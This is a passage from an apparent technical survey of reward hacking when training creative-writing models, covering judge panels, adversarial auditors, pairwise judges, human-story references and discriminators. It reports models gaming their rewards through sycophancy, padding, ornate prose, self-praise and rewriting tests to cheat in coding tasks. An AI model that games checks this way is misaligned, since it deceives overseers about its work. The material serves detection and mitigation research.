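A proper test could plant known biases in the judges, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with a judge to study how exploitation begins. A researcher could make judge A overrate one habit and judge B another, then compare four runs: A alone, the average of both judges' scores, random rotation, and the sequence A, B, A. In the last phase of the A, B, A run, the frequency of A's habit would show whether it returns. Blinded readers would also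 have to compare stories from the four runs.

When the judge changes between training phases, each new judge starts as a held-out judge and can reveal exploitation of the previous one. It is no longer held out once it starts giving rewards, so the developer should keep at least one judge out of the rotation for evaluation.

The developer also has to decide when to switch judges. Mahmoud and colleagues found a useful signal in the writing model's probabilities. They had the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it gave those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrowed as the model learned the rubric's criteria. In four runs, it tracked the held-out panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, while the judge's scores kept rising almost to the end. This signal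 would need testing for fiction, because a model can fully learn a rubric that omits what readers care about.

### Retraining the judge against new exploits

Panels and rotation both use judges whose errors stay the same throughout training. A developer can instead collect new exploits as they appear, teach the judge to reject them, and continue training. But a single repair is not always enough. In the earlier attempt by Baldo and colleagues to correct a reward model for counselling, the next training run produced mostly new exploits.

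*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARA, a two-stage method that searches for exploits before the main training begins.

In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A second, smaller network, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from genuinely good responses. It reads the reward model's internal activations rather than its score. The Hacker earns

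reward model's score + λ · log A

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. The Hacker also pays a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language. As the Auditor learns to detect one exploit, the Hacker has a reason to find another. The program also keeps a store of older exploits that the Auditor has missed and mixes them into its training, so that it does not forget them. Rotation between judges has no such safeguard.

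In the second stage, the developer freezes the Auditor and trains the actual model with the reward

reward model's score × A^γ

In one test, genuine responses had an average A of 0.89 and exploits 0.21, while the reward model scored the two groups almost the same. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. (The scores have to be positive, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

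The team tested ARA on three exploits. One was sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The others were overlong responses in a summarisation task and cheating on the tests in programming tasks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
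| No remedy | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained once | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Averaging several reward models undid 53% of the rise in sycophancy, 61% of the rise in length and 31% of the rise in cheating, but the helpfulness score in the sycophancy test fell from 79.2 to 66.9. ARA did better on all three exploits and kept helpfulness at 78.6. The reward model in the fourth row was also trained on the Hacker's exploits, so its weaker results suggest that the Auditor contributes more than the extra training data.

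ARA may also reduce exploits that its Auditor was not trained on. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut the average length of Llama-2-7B's responses from 347 tokens to 178. It helped less with cheating on tests, which fell from 61.3% to 48.2%. The drop in length counts against the idea that a model discouraged from sycophancy simply writes longer responses instead, but the team did not check whether the model picked up new stylistic habits.

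Fiction would be a harder case. Beigi and colleagues checked their examples of good responses against task-specific measures of success, which have no equivalent for stories. ARA flags responses as exploits when they score higher than the preferred human-rated example but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction. It could flag an original story this way, and it might miss purple prose if the people who compared the training stories often preferred that style. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss faults that come from the preference data itself. A developer who rents a judge through an online service also usually has no access to its internal activations.

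The Auditor's training ends before the main run begins. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, keep training the critic alongside the writing model. For each draft, the critic names one specific flaw that it expects to find, and a separate validator checks the claim. If the flaw is real, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the draft 0. If it isn't, the draft earns 1 and the critic 0. The goal of the whole system is

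max over the writing model, min over the critic, of the expected reward

This resembles taking the minimum over a panel, except that the critic searches for the criterion the draft is most likely to fail, so nobody has to list all the criteria in advance. As the model corrects one kind of flaw, the critic can get more reward by learning to find another.

The team tested RLAC on programming and on short biographies of real people. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the validator checked the critic's claims against Wikipedia:

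| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65% |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72% |
| Check of every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 87% |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 89% |

RLAC used about 77,000 checks, while the method that checked every fact used 439,000. Wu and colleagues also report that a critic that keeps learning works better than a fixed one.

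Without the validator, the critic could earn rewards by inventing flaws, and the writing model would learn to avoid whatever the critic complained about most. In fiction, a validator could check whether a character's eyes change colour between chapters or a dead character reappears alive, but not whether an ending feels earned. For that, the developer would need a person, or another judge model that the critic and the writing model could both learn to exploit.

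## Judging drafts in pairs instead of scoring them one by one

Most of the judges described so far score one draft at a time. Several developers of writing models claim that a pairwise judge, which compares each draft with a reference text, is harder to exploit. In all the training runs below, a language model wrote the reference texts.

### A random draft as the reference

*Writing-Zero*, from Alibaba, introduced a pairwise judge for writing and a training method to suit it. The judge, built on Qwen3-32B, identifies the kind of text the prompt asks for and writes criteria for it. It then critiques both drafts against these and a general list of criteria, and gives each draft a score from 0 to 10. The reward depends only on which draft scores higher.

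The training method is Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), a variant of GRPO. The program randomly picks one draft from the group as the reference, and the judge compares the other drafts with it. A draft that scores higher than the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other draft gets −1. BRPO doesn't subtract a mean or divide by a standard deviation.

Suppose the judge ranks four drafts C, D, B, A from best to worst. The table shows the drafts' advantages for each possible reference. The reference's own advantage is always 0.

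| Reference | A | B | C | D | Group kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | No |
| B | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| D | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | Yes |

BRPO discards a group when nearly all the advantages have the same sign, because the comparisons then give little information about how the other drafts differ. The reference may also be an outlier because the judge overrates some superficial pattern. The program adds up the advantages, ignores the sign of the total, divides by the number of drafts and discards the group if the result exceeds 0.6. With A or C as the reference, the result is 0.75. In groups of 16, the size in the paper's example, this removes any group whose reference ranks roughly in the top or bottom three.

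The filter gives limited protection against exploits. If one draft in a group of 16 contains a trick that always wins, the program discards the group when that draft is the reference. In the other 15 of 16 cases, the draft gets +1 if the group survives the filter.

BRPO's reward also doesn't reflect how much better one draft is than another. With D as the reference, C gets +1 whether it is better by a full point or a tenth of a point.

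### What the length figures show

The Alibaba team compared this system with the same base model trained with ordinary GRPO and a scalar reward model. The paper gives no unit for the lengths.

| Training | Mean length | Added self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar judge with GRPO | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise judge with BRPO | 1,292 | 58 |

If the first column includes the second, self-explanation accounts for 359 of the 580 by which the scalar model's responses were longer.

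Pairing may not explain the difference, because the judge and the algorithm changed at the same time. The scalar model was trained on about 200,000 comparisons of all kinds, and the pairwise judge on about 10,000 comparisons of writing. The pairwise judge also writes a critique first, and its general criteria include an instruction to mark down responses for unnecessary information. That instruction alone might explain much of the drop from 417 to 58. To isolate pairing, the team would have needed the same judge to score drafts one at a time, using the same criteria and with the rest of the training unchanged.

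The scalar run is also a poor comparison because its responses turned into largely unreadable gibberish early in training. Even so, it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, more than the pairwise model's 8.29. A held-out judge trained on Alibaba's own writing data scored it lower, at 2.83 against 3.84 for the pairwise model. That judge was itself a scalar reward model, so a scalar judge can detect this kind of failure, at least when the writing model has not trained against it.

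The human evaluation compared a different pair of models, both trained from a model already fine-tuned on example responses, one with each judge. On 166 prompts, evaluators preferred the pairwise version 28 times, preferred the scalar version 18 times and rated the two the same 120 times. If evaluators had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur nearly one time in five. Against the fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning, the pairwise version won 47 to 13. The evaluation is therefore clear evidence that reinforcement learning helped, but it doesn't show that the pairwise judge was better than the scalar one.

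The paper's printed examples suggest that these models still praised their own writing. When asked for a farewell card to a cat of 15 years, the pairwise version wrote a poem followed by five notes on its design, the last explaining how the ending raises the feeling to something eternal. It also added an analysis to a photo caption, but not to a message for a heartbroken friend. The scalar version explained its writing in all three cases, and it offered four different cards while the pairwise version offered one. The self-explanation figures in the table cover neither version.

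*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the judge, because it compares a pairwise judge with a scalar one under the same optimisation method. It also takes a random draft from the group as the reference, and its pairwise judge learned from story pairs that professional screenwriters had compared. Human evaluators preferred stories from the model trained with the pairwise judge 62.7% of the time. But that judge agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of test pairs, while the scalar judge agreed on only 54.1%, barely better than guessing. A more accurate judge should train a better model in either format, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pairing.

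The paper's graph of response length shows that the judge's critiques shrank from over 3,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,500 while it was learning to compare stories. The paper reports this only as a drop in the length of "responses" and takes it as a sign that good storytelling does not need excess length, but the graph doesn't track the length of the stories. Human preference is good evidence that the stories improved, but that preference doesn't show whether they became longer or picked up new tics.

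### What a comparison cancels

Suppose a judge's score for a draft is

score = q + b · L + c

where q is quality, L is length, b is the number of points that the judge adds for each extra word, and c is anything it adds to every draft for that prompt, perhaps because it likes lighthouses. Subtracting the reference's score gives

difference = (q − q_ref) + b · (L − L_ref)

The constant c cancels out because both drafts share it, but the length term remains. If b is 0.1 points per 100 words, a 900-word draft gets 0.4 points more for length than a 500-word one, so it wins even if it is 0.3 points worse.

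GRPO already removes c from single scores, just as it cancels a penalty that falls equally on every draft:

score − mean score = (q − mean q) + b · (L − mean L)

Averaging the pairwise difference over every draft in the group, including the draft itself, gives exactly this expression. So if a judge favors the same qualities when comparing drafts as when scoring them one by one, comparison cancels only what GRPO already cancelled.

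Turning the difference into +1 or −1 can amplify a slight bias. If a judge ranks four equally good drafts of 500, 600, 700 and 800 words by length, BRPO gives +1 to the drafts longer than its reference and −1 to the shorter ones, whichever draft it picks as the reference. Under the variant of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, the longest draft's advantage would be 0.15.

Pairing can still help if it changes b. A judge that sees both drafts may notice that the 900-word story contains no more than the 500-word one, which it could easily miss when reading the longer story alone. The with-and-without test for stock phrases can check this too. The judge scores each story and a padded copy separately, then compares the two side by side. If the padded copies win less often side by side than when scored separately, pairing has reduced the bias. The result may differ from one habit to the next.

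Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, argue that comparing drafts reduces exploits such as verbosity. Their judge writes criteria for each prompt and picks the better of two drafts from the same group. The winner earns 2 points and the loser −2. But they observed that models trained this way tend to drift towards writing poems and greetings that are too long and long stories that are too short. They therefore added a length penalty of up to 5 points, which is more than the 4-point gap between winning and losing. A poem that is far too long scores −3 even if it wins, while a poem of the right length scores −2 if it loses.

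For long stories, the penalty applies only below a minimum length, so a padded story loses nothing unless the judge marks it down for padding. Because *UniCreative* relies on a penalty to keep short pieces short, its results can't show how well comparison alone would have controlled length.

### Training against a pairwise judge for longer

A better test is to train a writing model against a pairwise judge for a long time and see whether it keeps improving. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) followed such runs on story prompts. At each step, the writing model produced two new drafts for a prompt, a judge picked one, and the team used DPO to train the model on that choice. All the judges compared drafts in pairs, so any exploitation happened despite pairing.

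To measure quality, the team trained a held-out judge with 32 billion parameters on LitBench story pairs. It agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of the test pairs. The team then had it label more story pairs and trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. Some smaller judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed with the held-out judge more often at every size.

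During training, the held-out judge compared stories from successive versions of the writing model, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. With a trained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the writing model's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the held-out judge would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. With the corresponding judge that gave only a verdict, the writing model's rating peaked at 961.

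The reasoning judge agreed with the held-out judge on 83.2% of a fixed set of story pairs, compared with 60.0% for the same model before it was trained as a judge. But at step 460, the writing model trained with the untrained judge had a rating of 542, slightly higher than the 501 of the one trained with the reasoning judge. Earlier in the run, training with the reasoning judge had produced the better writing model, so a developer's choice of judge would have depended on whether they stopped at the peak or at the end.

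Judges that gave only a verdict produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In some cases, an earlier version of a reasoning judge also trained a better writing model than the later, more accurate version. This may be because the test pairs, like those in LitBench, contain human stories rather than the model's own drafts. *Writing-Zero* reports a similar result. Its pairwise judge picked the preferred text in only 57.5% of creative writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the scalar judge, but the held-out judge gave a higher rating to the model trained with the pairwise judge.

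But these ratings come from one learned judge, not readers. The smaller judges learned from its labels, so an exploit that works on both would look like an improvement. The held-out judge also gives verdicts without reasoning, which could favour models trained with judges of the same type. A limited follow-up with a different held-out judge was inconclusive. Still, the fall from 803 to 501 and the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which a model trained with a pairwise judge learned to pass off refusals as good answers, are hard to reconcile with the claim that comparison prevents exploitation.

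### Which draft comes first

A pairwise judge can be biased towards either the first or the second text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which supplied example critiques for the judge in *Writing-Zero*, gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. The judge fine-tuned on those critiques initially favoured the second text, even though the team had kept only critiques with the right verdict in both orders. Further training on pairs in both orders brought the judge close to an even split.

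Raychev and colleagues had the judge compare every pair of drafts in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons, and dropped the pair if the verdicts conflicted. They also tried to make their reasoning judges more consistent by giving a correct verdict 2 points instead of 1 when the judge was usually right in both orders. The bonus had practically no effect, because GRPO divides it out. If six of eight verdicts on a pair are correct, each correct verdict gets an advantage of about 0.58 whether it is worth 1 point or 2.

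A cheaper arrangement comes from Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, who always put the writing model's draft second. They assume that the judge favours the first text, so the model has to write something clearly better to win. One comparison per draft is then enough. If the judge gives the first text a head start of h points, the draft wins only when

(q − q_ref) + b · (L − L_ref) > h

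The handicap makes winning harder, but the model can still win by padding. With a handicap h of 0.3 points and a length bias b of 0.1 points per 100 words, a draft as good as the reference wins if it is more than 300 words longer. Lei and colleagues told the judge to ignore length and to count severe repetition as a loss, which may lower b.

If the judge instead favours the second text, the same arrangement makes weak drafts win too often. A developer should therefore measure which position the judge favours before choosing a fixed order.

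### Fixed and moving references

*Writing-Zero* and *Rewarding Creativity* compare all the drafts in a group with the same randomly chosen draft. In *UniCreative*, each draft gets its own random opponent, which adds noise. If the judge ranks four drafts C, D, B, A from best to worst, D may face C and lose while B faces A and wins. Training then makes B more likely and D less likely, although the judge prefers D to B. These errors even out over many groups.

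A developer can also fix the reference in advance, for example by having another model write one text for each prompt. But the writing model improves and the reference doesn't. Once a draft beats the reference 99% of the time, all 16 drafts in a group win in about 85% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups under GRPO. A reference that is far too strong causes the same problem, because all 16 drafts lose.

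Lei and colleagues tested several fixed references with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on writing. They measured the results on WritingBench, here on a scale of 100:

| Reference for each prompt | Score after training |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| Text by the starting model | 86.80 |
| Text by Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| Text by DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best text from any of the models | 82.51 |

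With the starting model's own texts as references, the model soon won most comparisons and the reward stopped rising, but the final score was still within 0.2 points of the best result. With the strongest references, the model won so rarely at first that training became unstable, and it ended up worse than it began.

Lei and colleagues address this by changing the reference as the model improves. For each prompt, they collected texts from the starting model, Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and ranked them by a judge's score. The writing model's drafts are first compared with the weakest text, and as soon as one wins, the next text becomes the reference. Some prompts may have reached the strongest text while others are still on the weakest. In a separate comparison across three benchmarks, this method averaged 84.49, against 83.41 for training without a schedule.

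A reward that stops rising hinders learning but can limit exploitation. Suppose the judge overrates length and the fixed reference has 600 words. Once drafts are long enough to win every time, further padding adds no reward, so their length levels off. If the reference is instead one of the model's latest drafts, there is no such limit. A draft of 900 words beats one of 800, and once most drafts have 900 words, the next needs 1,000 to win. A moving reference therefore keeps the model learning but also lets an exploit grow for as long as the judge rewards more of it. The drafts in *Writing-Zero* did not grow this way. Their average length of 1,292 was close to the 1,251 of Alibaba's fine-tuned model, so that judge may have given little credit for length.

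The schedule in *Writing-RL* lies between these two cases because its references get stronger but there are only five. A model that wins its first comparisons by padding moves on to stronger references early, and must then beat them in whatever way the judge rewards. After it beats the last one, the reference stays the same and the reward can level off.

Lei and colleagues evaluated the trained models with judges that had not supplied rewards in training, and with annotators who chose between responses to 100 prompts. The trained models won more often than the best fine-tuned competitors. In another run, they replaced the training judge, Qwen-Plus, with DeepSeek-V3, and the average score hardly changed (84.30 against 84.49), so the gain does not depend on one judge's preferences. Pairwise rewards also led to a higher WritingBench score than single scores did, 86.98 against 84.50. However,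 only the pairwise judge had a Qwen-Plus text for comparison, and access to a good example may explain part of the gain. None of these measures counts padding or stock phrases, so they can't show whether the better-rated model also has a new tic.

Another weakness of references written by other models is that many of these models share habits, such as naming heroines Elara or ending on a moral. When a draft and its reference both end on a moral, the habit cancels out of the comparison just as the constant c does, so the draft isn't penalized for it.

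## Using human-written stories as the standard

Human writers share fewer of a model's habits than other models do, so some researchers use human stories in the reward. A judge can compare each draft with a human story for the same prompt. The training program can also add the human story to the GRPO group, as if the model had written it. Or it can train a second model, called a discriminator, to distinguish human stories from drafts, and reward the drafts that the discriminator classifies as human-written.

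### A human story as the opponent

Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT tried the pairwise comparison in *Right in the Right Way* (2026). They collected 25,000 highly rated Reddit stories with their prompts, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them, and trained it further with the variant of GRPO that only subtracts the mean. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared each draft with the human story, and the draft earned 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

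GPT-5.5 was the held-out judge on 200 test prompts. Model stories beat the human ones about 2% of the time before this training and just over 22% after it.

Training also changed the style of the stories. GPT-5.5 labelled the tone of more than half of them ominous, compared with 10% of the human stories. It classed about 30% as overwritten, compared with almost none from the fine-tuned model that training started from, so the overwriting came from the reward. One printed story ends with "Now.", "Come." and "Let us walk into the fire.", each in its own paragraph.

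Using human stories as opponents therefore didn't prevent exploitation, because the judge still overrates the same qualities. An ornate draft can beat a plain human story, just as a long draft can beat a short reference. A judge that compares one pair at a time also can't detect that half the other drafts are ominous.

Scores from the held-out judge, GPT-5.5, didn't reveal the problem either. GPT-5.5 was instructed to prefer precise language to ornate prose, yet it gave this model the highest win rate in the study. Either it didn't penalize much of the overwriting, or the model's other stories made up for it.

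Human stories can also be too strong for a small model to compete against, like the strongest references in *Writing-RL*. With a training judge as strict as GPT-5.5, the human story beat all eight drafts in about 85% of the groups at the start of training.

### Training a discriminator on human prose

A discriminator can learn what a model overuses because it trains on thousands of human-written and model-written stories. In 2018, before today's chat models, *No Metrics Are Perfect* used a similarly learned reward for stories about sequences of photos. Three of five crowd workers thought a person had written one of those stories.

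Damani and colleagues combined a discriminator with their pairwise judge in a method called VARL:

reward = (1 if the draft beats the human story, otherwise 0) × D

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the draft. A winning draft earns a reward equal to D, while a losing draft earns nothing, even if D is high.

For a feature that appears in a share ρ of human stories and a share π of drafts, the best possible discriminator gives

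D = ρ / (ρ + π)

Suppose the discriminator uses only tone, and 10% of human stories are ominous but 50% of drafts are. An ominous draft scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and any other draft scores 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. An ominous winner therefore gets about a quarter of the reward that another winner gets, and ominous drafts become rarer. Once they make up 10% of the drafts, both kinds score 0.5 and the reward no longer favors either. The model then writes ominous stories about as often as people do, whereas a ban would remove them altogether. This method also doesn't require anyone to list "ominous" as a trait to discourage.

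A habit that every draft shares is still a problem, as it is with a penalty, because all the winning drafts get the same low D.

The discriminator begins as a copy of the writing model with a layer that outputs a probability. It trains alongside the writing model on equal numbers of human stories and drafts. The team used only drafts that had beaten the human story, so that the discriminator would not simply learn to recognise bad writing. Half of these drafts were recent and half came from the whole run so far, to guard against forgetting, as in ARA.

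### What the discriminator changed

GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories from each model on 15 features, including genre, tone, pacing and type of ending. On these features, the stories were more varied and much closer to the human ones with the discriminator than with the pairwise judge alone. The win rate was only slightly lower, at 22%.

Both parts of the reward contributed. A model trained on the discriminator's score alone stayed close to the human stories but won barely more often than before. Using the pairwise judge with a stronger penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model brought the stories somewhat closer to human ones, though not as close as VARL did, and lowered the win rate. Damani and colleagues point out that this penalty works on single tokens, and a story can be overwritten as a whole even if no single token is unusual.

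This test of displacement is broader than most because the team didn't choose the 15 features to match a known exploit. But the features describe whole stories, so they can't be used to detect stock phrases. The printed VARL story, for example, repeats "the gearwork – oh, the gearwork –" almost word for word within a few paragraphs. No human readers compared the models, so all the evidence that the stories are both good and human-like comes from language models.

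The clearest evidence against displacement comes from the team's experiment with the *Countdown-Code* task, in which a model can either solve an arithmetic problem or cheat by rewriting the test. The model cheated in more than 96% of its answers under every version of the drift penalty, but in only 1% with the discriminator. The share of problems it actually solved rose from 20% to 60%.

Cheating started to spread at around step 30 of that run, then fell almost to zero. The team attributes the fall to the discriminator learning to recognise cheating once it was common. The example solutions came from OpenAI's o4-mini, not from people, and one in ten cheated, so the examples don't have to be perfect. But a rewritten test is much easier to spot than a story with slightly too many similes.

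When the team added the two scores instead of multiplying them, a cheating answer could still earn the reward for passing the test. Adding the scores would presumably cause the same problem in fiction, where an ornate draft could still earn the point for winning even if the discriminator rated it as certainly model-written.

### What can fool a discriminator

A discriminator will use any difference that separates human stories from the model's drafts, whether or not readers care about it. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs the full stories, it relied heavily on length. The drafts' lengths varied widely during training, and the win rate suffered. A writing model might also learn to imitate typos, or the thank-you notes that Reddit authors leave under popular stories.

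The team hid such details from the discriminator by having Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise every story under five headings (plot, characters, coherence, style and originality), with at most three sentences for each. The discriminator received only the summaries, and training became more stable. But the summaries also hide most stock phrases. If half the heroines were called Elara and the summaries referred to each as "a young healer", the discriminator might never pick up the repetition. A developer could detect it with a frequency profile of words and phrases like the one in *Antislop*.

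The writing model can also exploit the summariser's mistakes. The summariser is instructed to assess how original and how well structured each story is, so its summaries contain judgments as well as descriptions. If it labels any story with an unusual setting as original, the writing model can get that label by setting a familiar plot on Mars.

Even a perfect discriminator measures only how closely a draft resembles human stories. Many human stories are dull, so a dull draft can still score well. The pairwise judge is meant to reject such drafts, but it can't correct the low scores the discriminator gives to drafts that are better than anything in the collection, and so easy to tell apart from it. Training therefore pushes the model to write like popular Reddit authors, even where it could do better.

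### POLARIS: a human story in the group

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) combine an off-the-shelf judge, a long rubric and one human story in every GRPO group, without training a discriminator or a reward model. They developed the method at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind and used it to train Qwen3.5-9B.

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scores each story by

score = merits − faults + bonus − extra penalty

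The judge awards up to 100 points in total for six merits, including narrative arc, voice and vivid scenes, and deducts up to 151 for ten faults. It can also give a bonus and an extra penalty, each of up to 8 points, for anything the rubric leaves out. The judge must quote a short passage from the story for every fault it penalises.

Three of the faults (generic language, predictable plots and overwrought language) came from comparing human stories with stories by language models. The team added overwrought language after noticing that models trained to score well on the merits wrote purple prose. A story can lose 20 points for this fault, even if each metaphor is good, when there are too many of them.

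Judging drafts by their faults created a new exploit. Short drafts got inflated scores because they contain fewer sentences that the judge can find fault with. The team therefore scales down the reward of a draft that is shorter than requested, so that a draft at a quarter of the requested length keeps half its reward. A program also deducts points for repeated phrases, missed length targets and nearly empty responses.

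The human stories came from 100 short-story anthologies that the team bought, with work by 431 authors. The team selected 1,388 stories of up to 4,000 words and had Gemini 3 Flash write a matching prompt for each. Training took about 48 hours on four A100 graphics processors. The total cost was just under $500, including about $60 for the judge.

### How the human story enters the update

Each group contains five drafts and the human story for the same prompt. The judge scores all six, but the program calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ from the drafts alone. With r* as the human story's reward, its advantage is

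A* = α · (r* − μ) / (σ + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps and then stays there, so the human stories don't dominate training at the start. The program then makes the human story's tokens more or less likely, as it does with a draft's tokens.

Suppose the drafts score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and the human story scores 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.063, so with α at 0.4

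A* = 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.063 ≈ 1.26

The best draft has an advantage of 1.58, so the human story pulls slightly less than the best draft does.

The pull grows as the drafts become more alike. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.01 and the gap stays the same, A* rises to 8. Rajendhran and colleagues designed the method to keep the model learning when its own drafts all score about the same. But as the pull grows, more of the update consists of copying the human story.

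The human story doesn't change the drafts' advantages. If the 0.5 draft got its score because the judge overrates ornate prose, its advantage is still 1.58, the same as under plain GRPO. (Including the human story in the mean and standard deviation would have reduced it to 0.71.) Human references can therefore counteract the judge's errors by pulling the model towards human prose, but the errors remain in the drafts' scores.

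### When the judge prefers the model

The formula assumes that the human story scores higher than the drafts. Suppose the model improves, or learns to exploit the judge, until its drafts score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The human story still scores 0.6, so

A* = 0.4 × (−0.1) / 0.063 ≈ −0.63

When the model's drafts score higher than the human story, training makes the human story less likely. If the drafts scored higher by exploiting the judge, the countermeasure has the opposite of its intended effect and pushes the model away from human prose. POLARIS has no rule that excludes the human story in this case.

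This probably happened rarely in the team's own run. The held-out judge, GPT-5.4, gave the human references an average of 68.7 points and the trained model's stories 52.1, although some groups may have been exceptions. But it gave its own stories 72.4. A developer who used this method on a model that strong, with a similar judge, could expect a negative A* on most prompts.

Self-preference explains some of GPT-5.4's lead, but probably not all of it. In a comparison using an earlier version of the rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also scored GPT-5.4's stories above the human ones. On a second rubric, from the EQ-Bench Longform benchmark, both Gemini models scored the human stories higher, and only GPT-5.4 preferred its own.

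A simple safeguard would be to set A* to zero whenever it is negative. The model would then stop learning to avoid human prose, but it would also no longer be trained towards it. A falling A* is still a useful warning for the developer that the judge has begun to rate the model's stories above published fiction, though only readers can determine whether the judge is right.

### What the human references added

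To isolate the effect of the human stories, the team trained a second model with the same rubric and plain GRPO, using six drafts per group. A third model had only supervised fine-tuning on the same stories. GPT-5.4 scored the results on 180 new prompts:

| Version | All lengths | 8,000–12,000 words requested | Words written / requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 | −11.8 | 1.01 |
| Fine-tuning only | −60.6 | −71.2 | 2.26 |
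| Plain GRPO | 49.7 | 37.7 | 0.87 |
| POLARIS | 52.1 | 44.1 | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement came from the judge and its rubric. Human references added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 on the longest stories, even though no training story exceeded 4,000 words. They added 4.2 points at 3,000–4,000 words but nothing at 6,000–8,000. Each length range had only 30 prompts, and the team trained each version only once, so a second pair of runs could turn out differently.

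With fine-tuning alone, the model wrote more than twice as many words as requested and scored far below the model it started from. Damani and colleagues' fine-tuned model also got stuck in loops. They explain that such a model trains only on human text, so a small mistake leads it into text unlike any it trained on, and the errors accumulate. In their printed example, the hero takes five deep breaths and his heart swells with joy three times. He also meets a woman called Elara, a name that fine-tuning on 25,000 human stories had not removed.

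But fine-tuning on human fiction doesn't always fail like this. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, it produced prose that readers preferred.

### Did the purple prose go away?

GPT-5.4 also rated the stories on EQ-Bench Longform, which scores purple prose from 0 (least) to 20 (most). POLARIS scored 14.5, only slightly below the original Qwen model's 15.5 and well above the 6.8 for GPT-5.4's own stories. The penalty may still have helped, since training for the merits had made earlier models more ornate and POLARIS stayed about level. The team didn't publish a run without the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

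The model with only fine-tuning had by far the lowest score for purple prose, at 2.1, because its writing was too poor to be ornate. This inflated its overall score under the benchmark's standard formula, which weights forced metaphors five times as heavily as any other quality. The fine-tuned model scored 41.9 and the original model 32.2. When Rajendhran and colleagues weighted all qualities equally, the fine-tuned model returned to last place, with 26.0 against the original model's 42.6.

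Two readers with copyediting or freelance writing experience also rated the outputs for 20 prompts, without knowing which model had written them. Counting a tie as half a win, POLARIS beat the original model 67.5% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 80%. It did as well as Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size. The readers praised POLARIS's voice and atmosphere but found its style overloaded, with too much jargon and details that contradicted each other. One story opens with flagstones like oil slicks "that reflected the bruised purple of a dying twilight".

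Readers and held-out judges sometimes disagreed sharply. One ghost story scored 83 out of 100 with its automatic judge. One reader gave it 4 out of 5, while the other gave it 1 and called it "just bizarre".

These readers never saw stories from the plain GRPO run, so their verdict supports the whole recipe but can't show what the human references contributed. In the training judge's ratings, the run with references had slightly less generic language and slightly fewer predictable plots, but the model may have learned to exploit that same judge. It is therefore still unproven that human references reduce exploitation.

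### Imitation, copying and copyright

A model that learns from a collection of human stories also learns its mix of genres and tones. In the POLARIS collection, 28% of the stories come from anthologies of literary realism, 4% from romance and 3% from crime, and the most common tone by far is serious and literary. A model that learns from such a collection could write crime stories that read like quiet literary fiction, which a reader who wanted a detective story might consider a new tic.

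The model can also memorise the reference stories. Rajendhran and colleagues tested POLARIS with 500 prompts from the training set, and no response shared 50 or more consecutive tokens with the original story. They then made copying much easier by supplying the first 50 to 200 tokens of a story and the text that had stood in for the model's reasoning during training. In about 17% of 400 attempts, the model reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens. In 6–7%, it reproduced all 2,048 tokens the test checked, which is well over a thousand words.

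This is a surprising amount of copying, since the run went through the stories only once. Some of the stories date from the first half of the twentieth century, and Qwen may have learned them in pretraining. The paper reports no test of whether the original model could already reproduce them. The copying test also counts only exact matches, so it would miss a borrowed plot or a closely paraphrased scene.

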